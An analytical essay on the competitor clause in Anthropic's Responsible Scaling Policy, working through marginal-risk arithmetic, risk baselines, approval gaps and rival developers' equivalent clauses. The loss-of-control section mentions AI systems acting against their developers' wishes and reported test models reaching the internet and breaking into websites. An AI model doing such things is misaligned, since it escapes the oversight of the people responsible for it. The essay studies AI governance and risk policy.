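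The Chinese model Kimi K2 had come fairly close to o3 in biology in summer 2025. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, found that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight successor from January 2026, was in line with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, American models much newer than o3, on a broad test of visual reasoning. Although that test does not measure biology, it was by then reasonable to forecast that an open-weight model would soon pass CBRN-3, if one had not done so already.

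### Whether the trigger had been met

A reasonable reader could have concluded that the clause's condition had been met. The case for open-weight models was good by January 2026, since under the footnote an actor only had to be on track, and nobody could claim that their safeguards were equivalent. The case for Grok 4 was also respectable from August 2025, if xAI's inability to rule out dangerous capabilities was enough. Both arguments depend on the premise that crossing CBRN-3 without adequate protection was itself a serious risk for the world, which Anthropic's explanation of the threshold implies.

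A stricter reader could have taken "pass" to require proof, and "on track" to require a forecast based on biology tests rather than general progress. By that standard, the evidence was too weak. None of these evaluations measured whether a novice could make a weapon with the model's help, and the OpenAI study put the Chinese models below High. The text allows either reading, and Anthropic had the final choice between them.

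In version 3.4, Anthropic later described a situation in which one developer pauses to put safety measures in place while others go on training and deploying systems without strong mitigations. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that this situation "has not yet arisen", though it thought it likely enough to prepare for.

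This situation differs from the one in the footnote. It requires a developer to have paused, whereas a rival could trigger the footnote while everyone, including Anthropic, continued at full speed. It also concerns what several developers are actually doing, but the footnote needed only one actor and allowed a forecast. It does not mention a Capability Threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research organisation, describes Anthropic's main justification as a collective action problem, in which a developer that slows down falls behind. The harm in the footnote was different, since Anthropic did not have to be at any risk of falling behind.

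Therefore, even if xAI or Moonshot AI had met every part of the footnote's trigger, Anthropic could truthfully say that the situation had not arisen. Version 3.4 does not address whether either company had met it.

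## Whether Anthropic's added risk would be small

If another developer met every part of the trigger, Anthropic could lower its Required Safeguards "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In the footnote, Anthropic inferred from the other developer's conduct that the increase would be small, and did not promise to check this before acting.

Whether Anthropic's added risk would be small depends on how the risks from two developers combine. Unlike absolute risk, marginal risk counts only what a developer's models add to the risk others already create. In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) think that looking at marginal risk is generally sensible. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability, and a comparison is often easier.

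"Attributable to us" can mean all the risk that Claude adds to the world, or only the risk added by giving Claude weaker safeguards instead of the full ones. The examples below use the second meaning because Anthropic would be deciding about the safeguards.

In these examples, R is the chance that the rival's AI causes a catastrophe over some fixed period, and x is the corresponding chance for Anthropic's AI. Anthropic's risk is 1% with the Required Safeguards and 5% with weaker ones. All the numbers are illustrative. Nobody has reliable figures for either company, which makes it hard to support a claim that an increase is small.

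### When each developer's danger is separate

If the two dangers are independent, the chance that neither company causes a catastrophe is (1 − R)(1 − x), so the total risk is 1 − (1 − R)(1 − x).

Suppose the rival's risk of causing a catastrophe, R, is 10%. If Anthropic's risk is 1%, the total is 10.9%. If Anthropic weakens its safeguards and its risk rises to 5%, the total rises 3.6 points to 14.5%. With no rival, the increase would have been 4 points. The rival's risk therefore reduces Anthropic's contribution only slightly, by excluding the cases in which the rival would have caused a catastrophe anyway.

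More generally, the total risk rises by (1 − R) times the rise in x. This increase is tiny only when the rival is almost certain to cause a catastrophe by itself.

| Rival's risk | Total, Anthropic at 1% | Total, Anthropic at 5% | Rise in points | Rise relative to the earlier total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.0 | 400% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% | 3.6 | 33% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 2.0 | 4% |
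| 90% | 90.1% | 90.5% | 0.4 | 0.4% |

The last column falls much faster than the one before it, so a company could make its contribution look small by comparing it with a total that others have already made large. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) warns against stating increases relative to the existing total. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean many more victims than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the row where the rival's risk is 50%, Anthropic adds only 4% to the total, but this still raises the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points.

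The increases also add up across the industry. With five independent developers, the total risk is 4.9% if each poses a 1% risk and 22.6% if each poses a 5% risk. Each developer would have added less than 4 points by weakening its own safeguards, and might have called that small.

*marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this to a laboratory whose dangerous virus experiments have a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory's work does not become acceptable because another laboratory is just as careless. The arithmetic supports the essay, since one such laboratory has about an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two have about a 21% chance between them.

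Williams and colleagues point out that people in biosecurity sometimes reason like Anthropic. These people may consider the added risk of one more laboratory working with a virus relatively low if several already do, compared with the risk of introducing a new pathogen. But those laboratories work under strict regulation, which AI developers do not. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator that it could relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

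### When a misuser can choose the weakest model

Anthropic's inference is much stronger if the danger comes from a person who can choose between models. Suppose an attacker knows every model on the market and picks the one most likely to help. Then only that model matters, and the total risk is the larger of R and x.

If the rival's risk R is 10%, Anthropic's risk x can rise from 1% to 5% without changing the total, because the attacker still uses the rival's model. If Anthropic weakened its safeguards so much that x reached 12%, the attacker would switch to Claude, and the total would rise by 2 points. The added risk is zero only while x stays below R, and footnote 17 did not require that.

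The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models whose weights anyone can download. If such a model only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere, its net added risk is minimal. The framework adds that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with what is already available, so a developer may not know whether this is true of its model.

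In their brief, Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to a rival's level, even if the two companies' models are equally capable. Attackers must know about the rival's dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The brief rates the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold, because different models can have complementary strengths.

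The increase can still be fairly small if these conditions hold only in part. In a hypothetical case with 100 would-be attackers seeking biological weapons, 80 find the rival's model, which gives each a 10% chance of success. The other 20 keep using Claude because they already have an account or have never heard of the alternative. If each of those 20 has a 1% chance of success with Anthropic's full safeguards and a 5% chance with weaker ones, weakening the safeguards raises the expected number of successful attacks from 8.2 to 9, an increase of 0.8. Without the rival, all 100 would have used Claude, and the increase would have been 4. The rival's model therefore reduces Anthropic's contribution by four fifths, but most people would not call 0.8 additional successful biological attacks a small increase.

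The models may also differ in ability. CBRN-3 was a minimum, so two models could both pass it even if one was much more useful for making a weapon. If Claude were the more useful one, an attacker might prefer it even if its safeguards were somewhat harder to defeat. Footnote 17 compared the rival's safeguards with Anthropic's, but its only test of capability was whether the rival had passed the threshold.

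Even when an attacker can substitute one model for another, it is odd to conclude that nobody is responsible. If Anthropic and the rival each pose a 10% risk, the total risk is 10%, and removing either company would not reduce it. Each could truthfully say that its marginal risk was zero. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine operator could argue that the worker would have become ill without the exposure at its mine. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every operator liable.

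The example does support Anthropic's position in one respect, though. Anthropic could not have stopped a well-informed attacker by protecting Claude, just as no single mine could have saved the worker by protecting its staff. Only rules that bind every developer would stop such an attacker, so it made sense for Anthropic to promise in the same footnote to seek regulation.

### Misuse, stolen weights and loss of control

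Footnote 17 applied to any Capability Threshold, regardless of the kind of danger, but the inference holds much better for some kinds than for others.

Deliberate misuse is closest to the case in which the attacker picks the weakest model, especially when the rival has published its weights. A patient attacker can download the model, remove its refusals and use it in private, where the developer cannot notice and close the account. Anthropic's safeguards would then mostly stop people who did not know about the open model or lacked the skill or computers to run it. These may well be the novices whom CBRN-3 was about, so lowering the safeguards would still add some risk. Anthropic's argument is weaker for a closed rival such as xAI, which can still improve its filters, block a user or withdraw its model. If Anthropic has lowered its own safeguards in the meantime, an attacker who loses access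 to the rival's model can move to Claude.

Whether the rival's model is open matters even more for theft of weights, because nobody needs to steal Claude to get abilities they can download for free. Google DeepMind uses this argument in its own framework. In a passage that Williams and colleagues quote, the company says it may adjust its security levels if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. According to the brief, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI permits comparisons with open models when a developer decides on security, but is less clear about safeguards against other risks.

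If the rival keeps its weights closed but guards them poorly, the two thefts are partly substitutes and partly independent. Thieves who want any dangerous model will go for the easier target. But a thief often relies on an opening that exists at only one company, such as a flaw in Anthropic's network or an employee who can be bribed. Such openings arise separately at each company, so the formula for independent dangers fits these thefts better, and the world would have two chances of a dangerous model being stolen instead of one.

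Anthropic had already made a different argument about the marginal risk of theft in the main text of version 2.2. The ASL-3 Security Standard did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company, or about ten other groups with state-level resources, because Anthropic expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This argument depends on what the thief can already do, regardless of how competitors behave.

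Anthropic's inference is weakest for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot stop it. This danger does not depend on someone choosing the model with the weakest safeguards, and a disaster with a rival's system does not prevent one with Claude. Anthropic's thresholds for automated research were partly about this danger. For a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job, the Required Safeguards included a written case that identified the main risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. Under the footnote, Anthropic could have lowered this requirement too, on the grounds that another company had not met it.

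Williams and colleagues think the total risk is even less likely to stay the same for loss of control than for misuse. If one risky model has a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, two such models could double that chance. They add that several escaped models might amplify each other's harmful behaviour, or exchange code and strategies. The total risk could then exceed what the formula for independent dangers gives.

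There is some evidence that the hazard arises separately at each company. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported cases since July 2026 in which models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some of the models reached the internet and broke into websites, so far without significant consequences. These incidents were far from catastrophes, but one company's incident did not prevent the others.

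A footnote to the LessWrong essay says that the risks are not really independent, because all the developers use similar technology. If that technology is safe, perhaps no developer will lose control of its AI, and if it is not, several might. In the extreme case, Anthropic's AI causes a catastrophe only if the rival's AI would have done so too. The total risk is then again the larger of R and x, even though nobody is choosing between models.

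This is the best argument for applying Anthropic's inference to loss of control, but it is probably too weak to justify doing so. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the training methods every developer uses are unsound, and that catastrophes happen only if they are. In that case, the rival has a 50% chance of causing one, and Anthropic independently has a 5% chance with its full safeguards or a 25% chance with weaker ones. The overall risks are the same as before, 10% for the rival and either 1% or 5% for Anthropic. When Anthropic weakens its safeguards, the total risk rises from 10.5% to 12.5%. The shared cause reduces the increase from 3.6 points to 2, which is still half the 4-point increase there would be with no rival.

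The safeguards Anthropic would lower are also mostly its own, such as its monitoring and the security of its model weights. Two companies may train their models in similar ways, but one company's monitoring can fail while the other's works.

The case for the clause is therefore strongest when a rival publishes the weights of a model that can help with weapons and is about as capable as Claude. This was also one of the likelier ways for the clause to come into use, because Anthropic had specified its safeguards most fully for CBRN-3. But Anthropic did not say in footnote 17 that the argument was weaker for a rival that kept its weights private, or for automated research.

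### What to compare the risk with

A statement about marginal risk means little unless the reader knows the baseline. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) define a pre-AI baseline as one that leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023, and a post-AI baseline as one that includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies don't consistently specify which baseline applies.

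Anthropic used both baselines in a single policy. It kept the 2023 baseline for CBRN-3, but in footnote 17 it used a baseline that included the rival's model. The same version of Claude could therefore count as a large risk under the main text and a small one under the footnote.

With a post-AI baseline, risk can grow through steps that each look harmless. Suppose every new model adds 1 point of risk, and developers consider 1 point acceptable. After ten releases the total has risen by 10 points, but no developer has reported an increase of more than 1. Alaga and Chen warn that each model may look incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites their paper for the same worry, which it calls a "boiling frog" dynamic. It contrasts judging a model by the risk it adds with traditional risk management, which measures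 the likelihood and severity of harm before and after protective measures. The LessWrong essay adds that a developer can make any single increase look as small as it likes by releasing models more often, with a smaller improvement each time.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new language model with others on the market could be a valuable way to determine its marginal risk. But it warns that if developers use existing models as the baseline, the overall risk could easily grow exponentially as they release more models each year. It is most critical of developers who compare a new open-weight model with their own previous one, which it calls "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". The footnote did not let Anthropic do this, because it required a comparison with another actor's model, but two companies that take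 turns using each other's models as the baseline can increase risk in the same way.

Other researchers use a world without language models as their baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates how often a harm would occur without the models, using historical rates, case studies and expert reviewers, and then estimates how much the models add. It notes that this works differently for loss of control, which has no such baseline. Koessler and colleagues similarly think thresholds should usually refer to marginal risk when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, but not when it creates a new one, such as rogue AI.

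The same paper raises the question of whether a company should count the risk from AI systems that it expects its competitors to build. If companies do, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Anthropic counted such systems in footnote 17, since a rival only had to be on track to pass a threshold.

A post-AI baseline is still useful to a company deciding whether to spend a year on better safeguards, because the company needs to know what difference they would make in the world as it is. If attackers can already download an equally dangerous model, comparing Claude with the internet of 2023 will greatly overstate how many people those safeguards would protect. But a post-AI baseline alone can't show whether the resulting level of risk is acceptable, so someone also has to track the total risk. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use,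 disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

In footnote 17, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk, but it named no baseline and no figure above which an increase would no longer count as small. Other companies had similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it examined below 25% on defining tolerable risk in terms that outsiders could verify. It also lowered Google DeepMind's score because the company's framework allowed it to justify deployment by its marginal risk relative to competitors.

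Without a figure for how small the added risk must be, the company that wants to release a model decides what counts as small. GovAI points out that if Anthropic had kept its pause commitment and relied on the clause to avoid pausing, it would have had an incentive to argue that the added risk was small even when it was not. Honest staff could also underestimate the risk, because they know their own safeguards well and may see only the failures of a competitor's.

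### The argument that a careful developer should not stop

Anthropic has a better argument for continuing than the one in the footnote, and it does not depend on the company's own risk being small. A careful developer that stops may lose its influence over other developers and its ability to do safety research on the most capable models, which would make the others more dangerous. On this view, x should not simply be compared with R, because R depends on whether Anthropic continues.

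Suppose the rival poses a 10% risk if Anthropic stops, and Anthropic then poses none. If Anthropic continues with its full safeguards and adds a 1% risk of its own, the total falls only if its influence brings the rival's risk below about 9.1%, which seems achievable. If Anthropic continues with weaker safeguards and adds a 5% risk, its influence must bring the rival's risk below about 5.3%. Anthropic would then have to nearly halve the risk from a company that, by the terms of the clause, had declined to adopt equivalent protections.

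*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, gives the fullest recent account of how this influence might work. Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how developers build it, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that Anthropic makes the overall risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist, because other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes and have to compete with it for staff. When a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

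This is plausible, and a formula with fixed risks leaves out this sort of benefit. But the evidence comes from Amodei himself, who has an obvious interest in the conclusion. It also concerns practices that other companies were willing to copy, whereas the clause applied when a rival had not matched Anthropic's safeguards.

A commenter under the LessWrong essay used an example to show that one developer's marginal risk can be far less than its share of the total. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone and only a 10% chance of making it safe, and whichever gets there first decides what happens to the world. The risk of extinction is 89.28%. With only two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points.

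The example becomes an argument for staying if one number is changed. If the third developer has a 50% chance of making its system safe, its presence lowers the risk of extinction from 86.4% to about 76%. If its chance is 15%, the risk rises to almost 88%, even though it is still more careful than the others. This is because a third developer makes it more likely that somebody builds the dangerous system, and it needs a nearly 19% chance of making its own system safe to offset that. A developer that is only slightly safer than its competitors can therefore do harm by taking part. If it lowers its safeguards towards theirs, it gives up the advantage that justified its presence.

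Anthropic would also have to keep its influence after the decision. Recruits could not praise a safeguard that the company had just dropped, and competitors might take the decision as proof that the safeguard was never practical. Anthropic might keep its influence by staying clearly ahead of the others on safety, or by explaining the decision frankly. But lowering its standards further would leave others with less to copy.

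The argument also requires that Anthropic would lose a great deal by stopping. Under section 6.2, it could have gone on selling weaker models, doing safety research and lobbying while it finished its protections. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a unilateral pause would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going. That may be true of a long pause in a close race, but a company can have influence without leading. Amodei himself writes that his strategy still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. This fits poorly with the remark "you can't do safety from second place", which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, attributes to Anthropic in a list of complaints reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If Amodei is right, a pause would reduce Anthropic's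 influence without ending it, and the company would have to show that this loss outweighed the risk that pausing avoided.

Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A faster race leaves every developer less time for safety work and could raise R. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a blog post replying to him, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as well as to compete on safety. If Anthropic's best practices are still inadequate, as the post maintains, the competition on safety doesn't make up for the faster race. Much of the disagreement is about whether developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, as Amodei believes. If he is right, a careful leader can prevent a disaster, but the critic assumes that careful and careless developers are both likely to fail, in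 which case another fast competitor mainly brings the failure closer.

Anthropic has since provided a small test of what happens to a developer that slows down, and it evidently did not lose its audience. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Axios). Fortune reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Within hours, OpenAI's leaders published a statement proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become, according to UA.News (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*).

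But the delay was for about six weeks, and Anthropic continued its smaller research projects. OpenAI proposed limits but did not announce a matching delay. Under version 2.2, a pause would have lasted until Anthropic met the ASL-3 Security Standard. That could have taken much longer than six weeks, giving a competitor time to overtake Anthropic.

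## The conditions attached, compared with other developers' versions

If Anthropic used the competitor clause, it had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and lobby the US government for regulation. Neither duty would have made Claude itself safer, so their value would have depended on what Anthropic admitted and what regulation it asked for.

### Acknowledgement and lobbying

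Anthropic did not specify in footnote 17 to whom it would acknowledge the risk, or in how much detail. A single sentence saying that AI systems, including Claude, now posed a serious risk might have been enough. A more useful statement would have given Anthropic's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, Claude's contribution to it, and how much the weaker safeguards had increased that contribution. The footnote required only the total, and nobody could have worked out from that whether Anthropic's own increase was small, even though that was the company's whole reason for lowering its safeguards.

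Anthropic also did not specify how much it would lobby, for how long, or what the lobbying had to achieve, and it was already trying to influence legislation while the clause was in force. In 2025 it urged California to pass SB 53, an AI transparency bill, and proposed a federal framework, for which it wanted "flexible, lightweight requirements". The framework would require the largest developers to publish their methods for managing serious risks and a summary of each model's tests, and to protect whistleblowers.

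That work probably would not have satisfied the footnote. Anthropic had promised to seek regulation that would reduce the risk to acceptable levels, and a duty to publish does not by itself protect a dangerous model. On a fair reading, Anthropic would have had to seek much stronger rules, such as binding minimum safeguards for every model past CBRN-3.

But the duty concerned only the US government. If the other developer were Chinese, an American safety law would not directly control how it trained its models or whether it published the weights. The law would mainly bind Anthropic and its American competitors. Anthropic had also promised only to try, so if Congress refused to act, the company could have kept the lower safeguards without breaking its promise.

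### The approval route

On the most natural reading, Anthropic would have had to amend the policy to use the clause. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would propose the change, and the Board would approve it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic would publish the change before it took effect and record the differences in a changelog.

This was stricter than the policy required for most decisions, since the chief executive and the RSO could approve interim measures and judge thresholds and safeguards by themselves.

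The approval process had gaps, though. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could advise against the change but could not vote on it. Anthropic set no minimum notice period, so it could have published the new text and applied it the same day. It also did not promise the Board an independent estimate of the added risk, so the directors might have had to rely on the two executives who wanted the change.

Anthropic's staff were another possible check. The company promised to share summaries of its capability and safeguards reports with them, and not to impose non-disparagement agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. An employee who thought the added risk was large could therefore have said so publicly. The anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy would have helped less, because a reduction the Board had approved would not be a breach.

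Smaller relaxations might not have needed the Board. The two executives could have made the ASL-3 red-teaming test easier to pass by counting a rival's unprotected model among the "other available tools", without an amendment, an acknowledgement or any lobbying.

The footnote's duties would also have applied only if Anthropic cited a competitor as its reason for amending the policy, so Anthropic could have avoided them by citing a different reason.

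### What Anthropic left out

Footnote 17 set no minimum level of protection. The ASL-2 Standard might have served as one, since it was the default for every model and the footnote mentioned only the Required Safeguards for models past a threshold. Under ASL-2, Anthropic trained its models to refuse harmful requests, used automated systems to detect misuse, paid outsiders who found serious jailbreaks, and maintained enough security to stop most opportunistic attackers. But if Anthropic had returned to ASL-2, it would have removed every safeguard added because of the CBRN-3 threshold.

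Anthropic had promised to notify a US government body if a model required stronger protections than ASL-2. If it had lowered the requirement for CBRN-3 models to ASL-2, later models of that kind would no longer have required anything stronger, so on a literal reading Anthropic would not have had to notify anyone about them.

No outsider had to verify the decision either. Anthropic commissioned a review of its compliance about once a year, but limited it to procedure and excluded "substantive outcomes". The reviewer could have confirmed that the Board had voted and that Anthropic had published the text in time, but the review did not cover whether the other developer was dangerous or the added risk was small.

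*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticizes the policy more broadly, in ways that also apply to this clause. It argues that the main safety decisions involve little more than the chief executive and the RSO deciding, and suggests strong third-party auditing as a more ambitious alternative. It also argues that the policy fails the "LeCun test", which asks whether the text would be good enough if other companies adopted it. The test is named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts that AI poses a catastrophic risk. An executive who shared his doubts could have followed footnote 17 sincerely and found almost any increase small. The writer later softened the complaint, accepting that general commitments can be better than specific ones because nobody knows yet which protections will work best. The writer added, however, that strong versions of such commitments require external auditing.

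The clause also had no time limit, and Anthropic had no duty to restore its safeguards if the other developer improved its own, withdrew its model, or turned out never to have crossed the threshold. The closest thing to an expiry date was a rule that the company revisit and re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, but after a reduction the executives could have re-approved them against the lower standard. Since March 2025 Anthropic had also promised to reconsider its list of thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards, but not when it moved down.

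### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's counterpart to the RSP is its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy for tracking and preparing for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. Version 2 (OpenAI, 2025) appeared in April 2025, six months after Anthropic introduced footnote 17. It added a similar exception, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the exception quickly drew criticism.

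OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement of the new version, gives four conditions that Anthropic's clause either lacked or put differently.

| Element | Anthropic, footnote 17 | OpenAI, April 2025 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Other developer's conduct | Passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures | Releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
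| Evidence | No standard of proof | OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed |
| Risk | Anthropic's added risk "would be small", given as its reason | OpenAI must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise overall risk |
| Minimum protection | None stated | Safeguards stay at a more protective level |
| Acknowledgement | The overall level of AI risk | The fact that OpenAI is making an adjustment |
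| Government | Lobbying for US regulation | None mentioned |
| Time limit | None | None mentioned |

**Confirming the rival's conduct.** OpenAI can lower its safeguards only after a rival has released an unprotected model, whereas Anthropic could lower its own if it expected a rival to release one. Two developers with OpenAI's clause could not both lower their safeguards just because each expected the other to release such a model, since one of them would have to release it first.

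OpenAI also has to confirm the change "rigorously", so uncertainty weighs against relaxing its requirements. If OpenAI had considered using its clause when xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, it could not have ruled out that the model was dangerous and poorly protected, but it could not easily have proved it. On a generous reading of footnote 17, that doubt might have been enough for Anthropic to lower its safeguards, while it would have given OpenAI a reason to keep its requirements unchanged. The drawback of this strictness is that OpenAI's clause does not cover a rival that guards the weights of a dangerous, unreleased model badly, although a theft could do as much harm as a release.

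**Public acknowledgement.** OpenAI promised to publicly acknowledge any reduction in its safeguards, but could do so without stating how dangerous AI had become. Anthropic promised to acknowledge that danger. It would also have disclosed the reduction if it lowered its safeguards by amending its policy, because it had to publish the new text.

Before OpenAI uses its clause, it has to assess whether doing so would meaningfully raise overall risk. If it finds that it would, the clause does not apply. Anthropic had simply inferred that its own added risk would be small.

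The two tests can also lead to different results. For example, a company might lower its safeguards and make its own models only slightly more dangerous, but prompt a third company to drop its safeguards in response. The risk attributable to the first company's models would have hardly changed, so Anthropic's reasoning might still hold. Overall risk would have risen considerably, and OpenAI would have to count that increase if it took its condition seriously and could foresee the reaction. But OpenAI's announcement gave no figure for a "meaningful" increase, so OpenAI has much the same freedom to judge its own case that Anthropic had with "small".

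**Staying more protective.** In its announcement, OpenAI wrote only that it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which most naturally means more protective than the other developer's. This gives OpenAI a minimum level that Anthropic lacked. If OpenAI has to stay above the rival for as long as the adjustment lasts, it must improve its safeguards whenever the rival catches up, which amounts to a partial duty to restore them.

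Companies can be hard to rank in this way because one may block more dangerous requests while the other guards its model weights better, and security arrangements are mostly secret. OpenAI could also satisfy the condition with a very small lead.

It is also unclear what level of safeguards OpenAI would be adjusting from. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about version 2, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If that is right, OpenAI could weaken some protections without using the adjustment clause. Anthropic could have done the same by interpreting its red-teaming test loosely, but it had at least described the result its ASL-3 safeguards had to achieve.

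According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison of how companies oversee their safety frameworks, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board receives information about decisions and may reverse them. Anthropic's Board, by contrast, had to agree before a policy change took effect. The power to reverse is still valuable, but directors who use it have to undo a decision management has already made.

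These conditions may not last. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It was still working on a framework to codify its practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes how it isolates models during research, monitors them inside the company and protects them against misuse after release. The April 2025 version of the framework is still the latest known, and OpenAI has not announced whether it will keep the adjustment clause.

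OpenAI's more recent public position suggests less support for such exceptions. On 30 November it proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company wants common standards so that developers who prioritise safety do not lose out to competitors. If every developer met such standards, none would have a reason to use a competitor clause, but that is far from certain, and OpenAI's proposal is not yet binding on anyone.

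### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind's security exception applies when publicly available models are about as capable and less well secured. It is better designed than footnote 17 in one respect, because it requires the company to compare the models' abilities. Under footnote 17, Anthropic could have lowered the safeguards of a much more dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's model that had barely crossed a threshold.

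In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind assigned the review and approval of response plans to internal governance bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council, according to the Future of Life Institute. An internal council may understand the technical questions better than a board of directors would, but it is less independent of the managers who want to release the model.

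Before a release, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and it may update the case afterwards. In an example from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the company's first critical level for help with weapons, but it had set off an early warning for help with cyberattacks. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its protections before it was required to. It is unclear from this example what the company would do if a competitor with a similar model had done nothing.

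xAI is at the other extreme. The Future of Life Institute identified no oversight body in its risk management framework, so it is unclear who would have to approve weaker safeguards. For three other developers the Institute found no public safety framework at all. A company with no published standard needs no competitor clause, because it can weaken its protections whenever it likes and outsiders have no text with which to compare them. Compared with that, even Anthropic's loosely written exception was an improvement.

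### Three companies lowering safeguards in turn

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published safety policies of twelve companies. The effect of a competitor clause depends partly on how many of these policies include one, because each company that lowers its safeguards may give others a reason to do the same.

Suppose three companies, A, B and C, have equally capable models and similar clauses. Each receives 100 requests a month for serious help with biological weapons. A and B each block 95 and C blocks 60, so 50 get through in total. Stronger filters cost money and annoy legitimate customers, so A would like to weaken its own.

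Under a clause like Anthropic's, A can point to C and choose any level it thinks it can justify. A decides to block 50. B now points to A and goes down to 40. C, which used to be the least careful of the three, then points to B and goes down to 30.

If every company has to stay more protective than the one it cites, A and B can both cite C, but neither can go below 61. C cannot lower its safeguards, because A and B both block more than it does.

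| Stage | A blocks | B blocks | C blocks | Requests that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95 | 95 | 60 | 50 |
| No minimum: A moves | 50 | 95 | 60 | 95 |
| No minimum: B moves | 50 | 40 | 60 | 150 |
| No minimum: C moves | 50 | 40 | 30 | 180 |
| Staying above the rival: A moves | 61 | 95 | 60 | 84 |
| Staying above the rival: B moves | 61 | 61 | 60 | 118 |

Without a minimum, the process does not have to stop at 180, because A can now point to C and start again. The rule that a company must stay above its rival ends the process after one round. But by then A and B have fallen almost to the level of the least careful company, and more than twice as many dangerous requests get through as at the start.

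OpenAI's condition about overall risk could prevent much of that fall. When A goes from 95 to 61, the total rises from 50 to 84, which looks like a meaningful increase. The true rise would be smaller if many of the people A used to refuse had gone to C instead, but A would need evidence of this before making the change.

A could avoid the condition by lowering its protection in small steps. If it blocks two fewer requests each time, each step adds only two to the total, but after 17 steps the total reaches 61. To prevent this, A would have to compare every step with its original level of protection. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement whether it would compare each step with the original level or with the previous step.

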